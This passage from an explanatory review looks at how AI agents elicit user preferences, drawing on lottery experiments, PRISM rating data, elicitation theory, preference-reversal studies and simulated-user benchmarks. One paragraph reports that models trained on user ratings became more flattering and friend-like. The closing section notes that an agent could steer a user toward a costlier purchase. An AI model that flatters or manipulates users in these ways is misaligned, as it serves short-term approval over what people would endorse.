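Finally, participants made their own choices in 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's past choices and another copy her written instruction, then counted how many of her new choices each copy predicted correctly. Participants didn't know that their new choices would be used to score these predictions, so they had no reason to match those choices to their instructions.

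The payment gave participants a reason to write a good instruction. A random draw picked one of four sets of decisions: the participant's own new choices, those of the agent given her past choices, those of the agent given her instruction, or those of whichever agent she had preferred. She then played one lottery from that set for real money. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions, since a chatbot might have written it, and six who had written nothing useful, including one who wrote only "select A".

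### A pattern that is hard to put into words

Six of the 13 pairs tested for a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Three of those pairs were as follows:

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
| 2 | $3 for certain | 20% chance of $4, 75% chance of $3 |
| 3 | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |

Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, the value of a lottery is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a person should take the safer option in pair 1 when u($3) > 0.8 × u($4). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($3) > 0.2 × u($4), which is the condition for taking the safer option in pair 3. So anyone who takes the certain $3 in pair 1 should also take the 25% chance of $3 in pair 3.

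Pair 2 also leads to the same conclusion. Both of its options include a 75% chance of $3. If that shared part pays nothing instead, pair 2 becomes pair 3, and a change that affects both options equally should not change anyone's choice. But many people take the certain $3 in pairs 1 and 2 but switch to the chance of $4 in pair 3. Some switch in the opposite direction.

The questions gave each participant four opportunities to switch in one of these ways. A quarter of participants never switched, 52% switched once or twice, and 23% three or four times.

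A person who switches is hard to describe briefly. "I avoid risk" fits her choices in the first two pairs but not the third, where "I go for the bigger prize" fits better. To write an accurate instruction, she would have to explain that she will give up some money for certainty, but that a small difference in probability matters little to her when nothing is certain. She may never have noticed this about herself.

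### What the agents predicted

| What the AI had to go on | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the 13 past choices | 73% |
| The 13 past choices | 74% |

The past choices gave better predictions than the instruction, and the difference is too consistent across participants to be chance. It is also small, at less than half a question per person over 13 questions. But an agent that knew nothing about the participant already got 65% right, so the instruction added only about six percentage points and the past choices about nine. By that measure, the instruction gave the agent about two-thirds as much information as the past choices did.

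No agent could have come close to 100%. Some of the harder questions came from an experiment in Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), in which most people gave different answers when asked the same hard question several times. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's 13 choices, using one number for attitude to risk and another for consistency. The model predicted 75% of the new choices, about the same as the AI.

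The agent did not need all 13 choices. Two well-chosen ones were enough to match the instruction.

On easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, the agent with past choices got 99% right and the agent with the instruction got 95%. Some of the second agent's errors may have come from following the instruction literally. One of the new pairs offered equal chances of $15.00 and $11.50 against a 25% chance of $15.50 and a 75% chance of $2.50. Almost anyone would take the first, but an agent told to "go for the highest prize" might take the second, and "highest" was one of the words participants used most.

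Past choices predicted better than written instructions for 46% of participants. The rest split almost evenly between those whose instructions predicted better and those for whom the two methods tied. Both methods were less accurate for participants who often switched in Allais's way, but accuracy fell more with instructions. Among those who never switched, the two agents were about equally accurate (78% and 77%). Among those who switched at every opportunity, the agent with past choices got 67% right and the agent with the instruction got 61%. The evidence that the gap widens with more switching was weak with Claude, but stronger when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

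### Instructions written by an AI

The instructions might have done worse than the choices because words are a poor way to describe an attitude to risk, or because people didn't find the right words. To separate these explanations, Ellis and Huang had Claude write an instruction for each participant, based on the same 13 choices and the same writing directions the participant had seen. A fresh copy of Claude then used the AI-written instruction to predict the new choices, and got 73% right. This was significantly better than with people's own instructions, and not significantly different from the 74% for predictions based on the choices themselves.

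The AI-written instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, and used terms such as "expected value" more often. An agent following the AI-written instruction reproduced 80% of a participant's 13 original choices. An agent following the participant's own instruction reproduced only 70%, even though the participant could look at those choices while writing it.

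So a page of text can give an agent nearly everything it would have learned from the choices, but most people don't write that text unaided. This is encouraging for interviews, which also produce text. However, Claude got its information from the choices, without interviewing anyone. The result shows that these people's preferences can be described well in text, but not whether an interviewer could have elicited that description by asking questions. An interviewer might manage it by asking the participant to make a few lottery choices during the conversation, but then the interview would work partly by observing her choices.

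Ellis and Huang's comparison also doesn't show whether participants would have recognised themselves in the AI's description. Even if they had, choice blindness would make their agreement weak evidence that the description was accurate.

### Choosing between the two methods

When participants decided which agent should act for them, 61% chose the one given their past choices. Overall, 64% picked an agent that did at least as well as the other, but this figure includes people for whom the two agents tied. Among the rest, about as many picked the worse agent as the better one, and Ellis and Huang could not distinguish the success rate from chance. Always using the agent given past choices would have been at least as good as the alternative for nearly three-quarters of participants, so this fixed rule would have served them better than their own judgement.

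Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants could earn a bonus by guessing how many questions each agent would get right, and 82% had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the agent based on their written instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on their past choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated the difference. The people who relied on their instructions had also written worse instructions than those who relied on their past choices.

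When participants explained their decision, 76% mentioned how capable the AI was, and only 49% mentioned how well they had expressed themselves. A user who thinks mainly about the AI's abilities may not suspect that her instruction is the problem. So if a product offers a box for instructions and an optional interview, the users with the vaguest instructions may see no need for the interview.

### When an instruction and past choices conflict

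Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both the written instruction and the past choices. The two pointed to different lotteries in 891 of 3,471 cases (about a quarter). Claude followed the instruction in two-thirds of these conflicts. GPT-5.4 followed it in 49% of the conflicts in its own run. Ellis and Huang think this difference fits what is known about how the two companies train their models.

Each pair has only two options, so whenever the sources disagree, exactly one is right. The three-point gap in overall accuracy therefore implies that the past choices were right in about 56% of the conflicts Claude faced and the instruction in about 44%. Claude leaned towards the instruction, which was wrong slightly more often. More information did not reliably improve predictions, because the result depended on how the model resolved the conflicts.

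Because models differ, two users with the same history and instruction could get different deals if they negotiate through different companies' agents. Suppose a tenant writes that rent matters most to her, but has twice paid extra to live near her work. An agent that follows her instruction will look for a cheap flat, and one that follows her history will look for one near her work. Neither policy is always right, since she may have changed her mind or taken a job where she works from home. An agent could ask her about the discrepancy, but the agents in this experiment had no way to do so.

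### From lotteries to bargaining

The experiment judges the agent by whether it predicts what people choose, which favours observed choices over written instructions. If a participant wrote that she wanted the highest average payment, but got tired in the new round and picked the lottery that looked safer, her instruction would count as wrong even if she still stood by it. Ellis and Huang chose lotteries partly to avoid such problems, because people choosing between small gambles face little temptation to put the present first or to look good in front of others. They note that when people do face these temptations, it is unclear which preference is the true one.

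Lotteries also differ only in their prizes and probabilities, and participants had made 13 relevant choices minutes earlier. Few people who negotiate have a record like that. A first-time tenant has never chosen a lease, and someone in a dispute with a landscaper has probably never settled one before. Past choices can also show a person's preferences only about things that varied among her options. In the earlier example of a botched job, A's past purchases would not show that she would give up $600 for an apology.

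The participants had no opponent either, so the agents never had to decide which of their users' preferences to keep from the other side.

Above all, nobody interviewed the participants. They were given an empty box, and most wrote a few short sentences. No one asked what they would do if neither option were certain. This mattered because no lottery in the new round paid a fixed amount for certain, so an instruction to take the guaranteed money would not have applied. The 71% is therefore the score for unaided writing, and an interview would have to do better than that. Later sections look at what a one-hour AI interview predicts and at instructions that steered agents trading real goods.

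### Ranking one's own priorities

A system can give people a list of considerations and have them rate how much each one matters, instead of leaving them to find their own words. Relying on these ratings assumes that people know what drives their choices.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 50 people who handle email at work. Participants saw pairs of imagined emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the task was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four factors by importance.

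On average, participants ranked urgency first, but urgency had no detectable overall effect on their choices. The effort of writing the reply had the largest effect. Lai and colleagues used a rule that weighted the four factors by participants' rankings, and it predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves reached 61.3%.

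Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency (an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06), so they were mainly wrong about urgency. The study also used only 16 different emails, and all the choices were hypothetical. Still, participants cited urgency more than any other factor, both when explaining each choice right after making it and in their comments at the end. Asking about particular occasions instead of general priorities looked promising earlier as a way to find preferences people haven't noticed, but it would not have corrected the mistake here.

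### What people say they want from an AI, and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale and viewed stated priorities more favourably. They used PRISM, a public dataset that another team collected in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to show how important certain qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of these qualities: factuality, helpfulness, writing quality, creativity, safety, coverage of several viewpoints, and reflection of the participant's own values. Each participant then held about six conversations with AI models. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same question, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100.

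The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. Chen and colleagues compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same question, so an easy question or a generous rater could not distort the results.

Of all the features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings about two points higher, and phrases such as "as an AI, I cannot" with ratings about two points lower. Length was in effect a hidden preference of the simplest kind, since the survey had no question about it and participants had little reason to bring it up beforehand.

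Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They measured the qualities in two ways. First, they counted features of each answer's text, using numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factuality, and phrases such as "consult a doctor" or "be careful" as a sign of safety. Second, they used participants' ratings, given after each conversation, of how factual, safe or creative the best first answer was. They averaged these ratings for each model to get a profile of how people perceived it on each quality. They built the profiles from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

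On average, what people had said they wanted did not reliably match what they rewarded when qualities were measured with the text counts, but it clearly did when they were measured with the profiles. With the profiles, participants who placed a quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities gave about 0.9 extra points to models that were one standard deviation above average on that quality. The corresponding figure for the text counts was less than 0.1. Someone who said she wanted factual answers did not reward numbers and names more than other people did, but she gave relatively high ratings to models that others found factual.

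The text counts were mostly poor measures of what participants perceived. Answers with more numbers and names hardly seemed more factual to them, while longer answers did. Participants used the "factual" slider to rate an impression, which readers form from many cues at once, including some that have nothing to do with accuracy. Some of the apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore came from how the researchers turned "factual" into something they could count. An analyst who had only those counts might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

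The profiles may also have done better because each one averages many people's opinions, which removes much of the noise, while a count describes a single answer. The seven profiles were very similar, because models that people found factual tended to seem helpful and well written too. The match might therefore have reflected only a general liking for good models. To check, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, such as safety with creativity, and the match disappeared. When they removed the models' general quality from the profiles, a weaker match remained. So people's priorities did contain specific information, though the averaging may have made it easier to detect.

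An AI negotiator faces the same translation problem. A tenant may say she wants a "fair" lease and judge quite consistently which leases are fair. But if the agent judges fairness by whether both sides have the same notice period, it may misunderstand her and recommend a lease she finds unfair, even though she stated her preference accurately.

### Why requests about length did better

Participants could also comment on each conversation in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests such as "too long" or "more detail". They found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% asked at least once for longer ones.

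These requests matched behaviour well. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave more. By Chen and colleagues' estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length about six points less credit than someone who never raised the subject, enough to cancel the usual advantage of a longer answer. The association was weaker but still clear when they used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length.

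An AI can act on a request for shorter answers almost directly, because the person names a property it can measure and says whether she wants more or less of it. She is also reacting to actual answers, whereas she set the sliders before she saw any. An interviewer could get both advantages by showing a user a draft agreement and asking what she would change. "The notice period is too short" is easier for an agent to act on than "I value security", although it may not explain why she wants a longer one.

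This evidence has weaknesses. The search for requests missed around four in five of them, usually because people had expressed them indirectly, and about a quarter of the passages it flagged were not requests. Requests also had no detectable link to the ratings in the same conversation, where one might expect the strongest link. Participants wrote their comments at the end, so they might have been reacting to later answers instead of the first ones.

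People's stated reasons for particular choices were less useful for finding out which features they rewarded. After each conversation, participants rated how much each of the seven qualities had influenced their choice of the best first answer. These ratings closely followed how strong they thought the answer was on the same quality, but were only weakly related to its measured features. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people can't observe what causes their judgements. A participant who says she chose an answer because it was informative may be describing her impression correctly without knowing that the answer's length helped create it. But she reported the reason and the impression at the same time, so she may also have adjusted one to fit the other.

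### How little personal data helped

Chen and colleagues finally tried to predict which of two answers a given person would rate higher in a conversation the model had not seen. A simple model that knew nothing about the individual, and treated everyone's tastes as the same, got 65.8% of the pairs right. They then added personal information:

| What they added to the simple model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
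|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Slider priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Slider priorities, linked to model profiles | +0.02 |
| The person's own feature weights, learned from her other ratings | −0.02 |
| Her requests about length and formatting | +0.13 |
| No personal data, but a more flexible model of everyone's tastes | +1.11 |

A participant's concrete requests were the most useful personal information, and they corrected about one prediction in 800. Using a better model of what people like in general helped more than eight times as much. Most participants had made no request that the search could detect, which limited how much requests could improve the average.

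Chen and colleagues did find stable differences in taste between people, especially in how much they rewarded length, but they couldn't estimate one person's tastes from about six conversations. Separate estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost unrelated. Simulations showed that this is expected with so little data, even if the person's tastes never change.

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, by contrast, the AI learned as much from two choices between lotteries as from a written instruction. The lotteries differed in only a few respects, and Ellis and Huang had designed the pairs to distinguish between attitudes to risk. Two answers from a chatbot differ in length, tone, layout, content and much else, so a preference for one of them could have many causes. The options in most everyday choices also differ in many ways. An agent that searches a user's history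 for her preferences may therefore need a great many choices, while one that can construct the options itself might need only a few.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small benefit from personal data in a live test. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four AI models without knowing which was which. One had learned from the participant's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred both to an ordinary model, but the personal version had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one.

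Training on ratings also made the models more flattering, wordier and more inclined to act like a friend. People rewarded these traits during the experiment, which lasted less than an hour, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits may do harm over time. As with the smoker who wants to quit, an AI could predict such choices correctly without giving people what they would endorse on reflection.

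When asked how they would like an AI to learn about them, the returning participants preferred stating their preferences or judging answers to having an AI draw conclusions from their demographics, chat history or psychological profile. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, by contrast, most people handed over their past choices instead of their instruction, but they had made those choices knowing that an AI would learn from them. People may object less to an AI learning from their choices than to being left out of the process.

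## Which questions to ask, and users who cannot yet answer them

An agent that needs more than a short written instruction has to ask the user questions. People delegate a negotiation partly to save effort, so they may lose patience with an agent that asks too many. The agent has to decide which questions are worth the user's time, and the user may not have an answer to some of them.

### What a question is worth

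Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (2015), worked out when a negotiating agent should consult its user. The agent is given the possible agreements, but not exactly how much the user would like each one. For each agreement, it starts with a range of likely utilities between 0 and 1, based on earlier negotiations or on the average user. Asking the user about an agreement reveals its true utility, but each question reduces the final result.

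Suppose an offer is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8 to the user, the other side would certainly accept it, and asking the user about it carries a penalty of 0.05. If the best known offer is worth 0.6, there is an even chance that the uncertain offer is better by 0.2. The average gain from asking is 0.10, which is more than the penalty, so the agent should ask. If the best known offer is worth 0.75, the average gain is only 0.025, so the agent should not ask.

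The agent is indifferent when the best known offer is worth exactly z, where

cost = E[max(u − z, 0)]

Here u is the offer's unknown utility, and E means the average over its possible values. In the example, 0.05 = 0.5 × (0.8 − z), so z = 0.7. The agent calculates this threshold for every offer it is unsure about and asks about the one with the highest threshold. It repeats this until the utility of its best known offer is higher than all the remaining thresholds.

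The economist Martin Weitzman found this rule in 1979 for what he called Pandora's problem. A searcher faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays to open each one, and can keep only one prize. Baarslag and Gerding proved that their rule is optimal by showing that offers can be treated as Pandora's boxes. The thresholds do not change as answers come in, so the agent needs to rank the offers only once, before it starts asking.

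The other side may also refuse an offer. The agent therefore values an offer at p × u + (1 − p) × α, where p is the chance of acceptance and α is what the agent expects to get by negotiating further after a refusal. If p is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the offer in the example is worth either 0.2 or 0.5, and its threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.4, because finding out how much a user would like a deal is less useful when she may not get it. Baarslag and Gerding use α because working through every way the negotiation could go would take too long, so the rule is only optimal if α is a good estimate.

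In the paper's example, an agent is buying software for a user, Alice. A risky offer could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and a safe one between 0.4 and 0.6. A third is worth 0.8 to 0.9, but the supplier has only an even chance of accepting it. Each question reduces her payoff by 0.2, and no deal is worth 0.2. The thresholds are 0.37 for the risky offer, 0.30 for the safe one and 0.325 for the third. The agent should ask about the risky offer first, even though its average value is the same as the safe one's, because Alice might value it highly.

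If Alice rates the risky offer below 0.325, the agent asks about the third offer and then proposes it whatever she says. It gives up 0.2 for an answer that cannot affect its decision. It does this because it may only propose offers that the user has valued, just as Weitzman's searcher may only keep a prize from a box that has been opened. Baarslag and Gerding impose this restriction because an unknown offer might be worse than no deal. But the agent already knows that the third offer is much better than no deal, so an agent without this restriction would skip the question.

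Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible agreements each. They compared it with asking about everything, asking at random, and two policies that asked about the offers with the highest expected value after costs. Their rule did significantly better than all four when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, it did exactly as well as asking about everything. At a cost of around 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away. However, they drew the users' true utilities from the same ranges they had given the agent, so its initial beliefs were always sound. An agent that started with mistaken beliefs about its user could ask about the wrong offers and never detect the mistake.

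### Guessing the answers

What Baarslag and Gerding's agent learns about one possible agreement doesn't change its beliefs about any other. A person could infer more from the same answer, and Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could too in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*. They used auctions in which people bid for combinations of items, since some items, for example a tablet and its pencil, may be worth more together than apart. Six items make 63 combinations, which is far too many to ask about.

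Each bidder had a software proxy. The auctioneer collected bids from the proxies, proposed an allocation with prices, and checked whether every bidder was satisfied. Proxies for dissatisfied bidders then learned more and bid again. Huang and colleagues counted how many interactions each bidder needed before the auction reached 75% of the greatest total value it could have produced:

| Type of proxy | Interactions per bidder |
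|---|---|
| Classical method, with no language model | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also guesses values it has not asked about | 4 |
| Same, with one open question at the start | 2 |

Letting a language model choose the questions saved almost no interactions. The savings came from having the model guess the values it had not asked about, and from one open question in ordinary language, which gave it more to base its guesses on. Guessing was less useful for getting every value exactly right. A hybrid proxy that began with guesses and later switched to the classical method needed about ten more interactions than the classical method alone to reach perfect accuracy.

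All 27 bidders were simulated, and the same model, GPT-4o mini, played both bidder and proxy. The model may be better at guessing its own answers than a person's, although Huang and colleagues found that a Google model gave similar values from the same descriptions of the bidders. The bidders also told their proxies the truth.

Both studies assume that the user already has an answer. Baarslag and Gerding treat a user's reply as certain, and Huang and colleagues fixed each bidder's value for every combination before the auction began. This assumption is reasonable for a familiar purchase such as jam, but someone negotiating her first lease may have no idea what a break clause is worth to her.

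### When the method of asking decides the answer

People can even give opposite answers to two questions about the same preference. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1972) demonstrated this in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, using a game at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas that visitors played with their own money. Forty-four people completed at least one game, including seven who worked as dealers.

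Players first chose between bets in pairs such as this one:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 11 in 12 chance of 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 chance of 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of 5 chips |

Both bets gain nine chips on average. Later, the computer showed each bet separately, and the player named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A random offer then decided whether they sold the bet or played it. As in the payment lotteries described earlier, players therefore did best by naming what the bet was worth to them.

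Someone who prefers the likely bet should want more money for it than for the long shot. But in the 229 cases where players chose the likely bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 185 times (81%). When players chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the likely bet only 10% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found this pattern in the laboratory (*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, 1971). Their explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win, but reduce it too little to account for the odds. The 79-chip prize therefore raises the price they name for the long shot. The size of the prize matters less when people choose between two bets.

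Players might instead have asked for high prices as a bargaining tactic, or because they wanted to keep and play the bets. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included bets that lost money on average, which players could pay the dealer to take away. Either motive would have made reversals less common with these bets. But in 76% of the cases where players chose the bet with a small chance of a big loss, they then offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the bet they had rejected.

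Most games were for only five cents a chip, and economists suspected that people would be more consistent if they had more at stake. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews their attempts to make the reversals disappear. David Grether and Charles Plott tested 13 objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Few people get that kind of practice at negotiating a lease or settling a dispute.

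Preference reversals also occur outside gambling. In an experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and said how much money each was worth to them. Forty-one per cent chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because it is easier to give a noble reason for choosing clean air, while computers bring prices to mind. Similarly, a claimant might choose an apology over $500 but name a price of $200 when an AI mediator asks what the apology is worth. Baarslag and Gerding let their agent obtain utilities by any method, but in this case the method would determine which settlement looks best.

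Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while they answer, especially about complex, unfamiliar things such as jobs, homes and surgery. They may still have some preferences beforehand. A follow-up experiment traced almost two-thirds of preference reversals to people overpricing the long-shot bet, which looks more like a consistent pricing error than a lack of preferences. Slovic warns, however, that this does not make choices the true measure of preference.

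### Users who have to learn first

A person can also be unable to answer a question because she does not understand it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking her which depth she prefers is useless until she knows how it affects where she can walk.

CoPref, their model of such a user, divides a product's features into three types, using terms from the economics of consumer information. A shopper can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. She needs to see examples before she can judge an experience feature, such as the style of a neckline, and she needs an explanation before she can judge a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics. In the model, a user starts with preferences about only a few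 features and forms a preference about another when the agent raises that feature in the way that suits its type.

Baarslag and Gerding's calculation can be extended to such a user. Suppose again that the offer is worth either 0.2 or 0.8, and that the best known offer is worth 0.62. If the user has only an even chance of being able to answer a plain question, the average gain from asking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.045, which is less than the question's cost of 0.05. If a short explanation would ensure that she could answer but raise the cost to 0.08, the average gain would be 0.09, so the agent should explain first.

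Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference about all ten straight away. Participants gave an answer 85% of the time after seeing the examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any answer that was not blank, so an answer may reflect a real preference or only an attempt to fill in the form.

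#### The CoShop benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which AI agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users. Each of the 300 users is based on a real customer, and the correct item is the last one that customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one based on the preferences she has formed by then, and the agent succeeds only if she picks the correct item.

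Among the five models tested, the highest score on any type of product was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. The best scores for films and books were 46% and 20%, both from GPT-4.1 mini. Searching was not the main obstacle for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the correct item 94% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time after a conversation.

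Unformed preferences halved GPT-5.2's average success rate across the three product types, from 57% when users could answer any question about any feature to 28% when some features required examples or explanations. The model also had trouble with ordinary elicitation, failing 43% of the time even when users knew exactly what they wanted.

The transcripts show why users learned so little. The models typically did not explain technical features, although their instructions summarised the theory behind the three types. They showed examples but often mentioned only the features the user had already brought up. In one in five of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the user to confirm something she had clearly said, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with full catalogue entries, its average score rose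 from 36% to 46%. Giving two of the models the user's past ratings did not help.

In CoShop, choosing a near-identical sweater counts as a failure, although a real shopper might be just as happy with it, so a score of 56% does not mean that 44% of customers would be dissatisfied. Saracay and colleagues also inferred the feature types from purchase histories, which made the author's name a credence feature for every simulated reader. An agent that asked a simulated reader "Do you have a favourite author?" would get no useful answer, whereas most real readers could reply at once. This classification may explain part of the low score for books.

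### Wishes that surface only when the agent raises them

*ACCORD* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, covers shopping and travel booking. The users reveal some preferences when the agent asks. Other preferences are flexible, and some are impossible to satisfy. For the impossible ones, the user reveals a fallback only after learning that her first choice is unavailable. The remaining preferences are "triggered". For example, a runner discovers that she wants carbon-fibre plates in her shoes only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. If the agent asks whether she wants anything else, she deflects the question.

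Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the five models tested. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied greatly with the type of preference:

| Type of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score high partly because the scoring gives some credit even when the agent fails to satisfy them. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of scenarios. The benchmark's creators call triggered preferences the hardest type in both domains, but in travel most models did about as badly or worse on impossible ones. Agents in the travel domain had only about 14 options for each booking, compared with more than a million products in the shop, so they may sometimes have satisfied a triggered preference by finding the right option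 for other reasons.

Impossible preferences are particularly relevant to negotiation because the other side will often refuse a user's opening demand. One simulated traveller wants an upgrade for under $150 but would pay $200 if necessary. An agent that takes $150 as her limit will report that no deal exists. To find the $200 limit, it has to tell her that no upgrade is available for under $150 and ask what she would accept instead. Instructing the models to consider their uncertainty before every step did not reliably help, and some weaker models then asked so many questions that they ran out of turns.

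*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier benchmark that is easier in one respect, because its simulated users always reveal a hidden preference when asked the right question. Four small models had to answer questions or summarise texts for users with up to three such preferences, and also played Twenty Questions. Success ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, all the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but 20% to 50% on shopping.

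In one conversation, a user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B focused on the regional dishes of Maharashtra and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth. Broad questions worked better at the start because they left more possibilities open.

The models had more trouble using preferences than asking about them. Their most common errors were contradicting a preference they had already learned and applying one only in part. In the test, the model gave a complete answer after every question, and a judge ended the conversation as soon as one answer satisfied all the hidden preferences. A real agent has no such judge, so it has to decide for itself whether another question is worthwhile.

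In another version of the test, where users could comment on a draft summary instead of only answering questions, GPT-4o mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that requests people make in reaction to actual answers are more useful than their general priorities. But Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real users would comment so readily.

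### What simulated users leave out

All three benchmarks use language models as users, so researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply. Researchers also write the hidden preferences themselves, so they can check what the agent failed to find, which nobody can be sure of with a real person.

But the simulated person may be unlike a real one. The Mumbai traveller's only listed preference was to avoid spicy food. When GPT-4o mini asked what cuisine the traveller enjoyed, the simulator answered that she especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food. When Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions, it answered that she was interested in Maharashtra. The simulator made up these preferences in response to the questions, much as Slovic says people do. The scoring didn't count them, so an agent could recommend somewhere the traveller had just said she didn't want to eat and still pass.

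Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real ones. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complained less when things went wrong. A prompt designed to make one simulator more realistic improved some of its habits but made it less realistic overall.

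Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Americans on 18 shopping tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the researchers chose those tasks after the agent had failed them five times in a row. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Changing the model that played the customer moved the overall success rate by up to nine percentage points.

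The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, and the agent succeeded less often with them (39% of the time, compared with 51%). An interviewer tuned on simulated users could therefore miss more of what some groups want without the tests showing it.

CoShop and *ACCORD* prevent their simulated users from volunteering everything at once, which addresses one of the faults Zhou and colleagues found. But their rules may make these users too passive. When an agent asks whether anything else matters, a real runner might mention an old injury, and the agent could infer a need for cushioning that neither of them had brought up. The benchmarks test whether an agent takes the steps their designers consider necessary, but only studies with people can show whether those steps work. The simulated users also have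 no reason to hide anything, so we can learn little from these tests about preferences that people deliberately withhold.

### Helping and steering

If people construct some preferences during an interview, the interviewer helps shape them. Slovic quotes an article in which he and two colleagues argue that designers of surveys about environmental values should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects". He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's concern that doctors may help create a patient's preference by explaining the options. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for how.

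The benchmarks cannot distinguish help from steering. In CoShop, the correct item is fixed in advance, so an explanation can only lead the user towards what the real customer chose. In *ACCORD*, mentioning carbon-fibre plates to the right runner always makes her want them, and the agent scores a point if it finds a shoe that has them. In a real shop, the same conversation could be good advice or a way to sell her a more expensive shoe.

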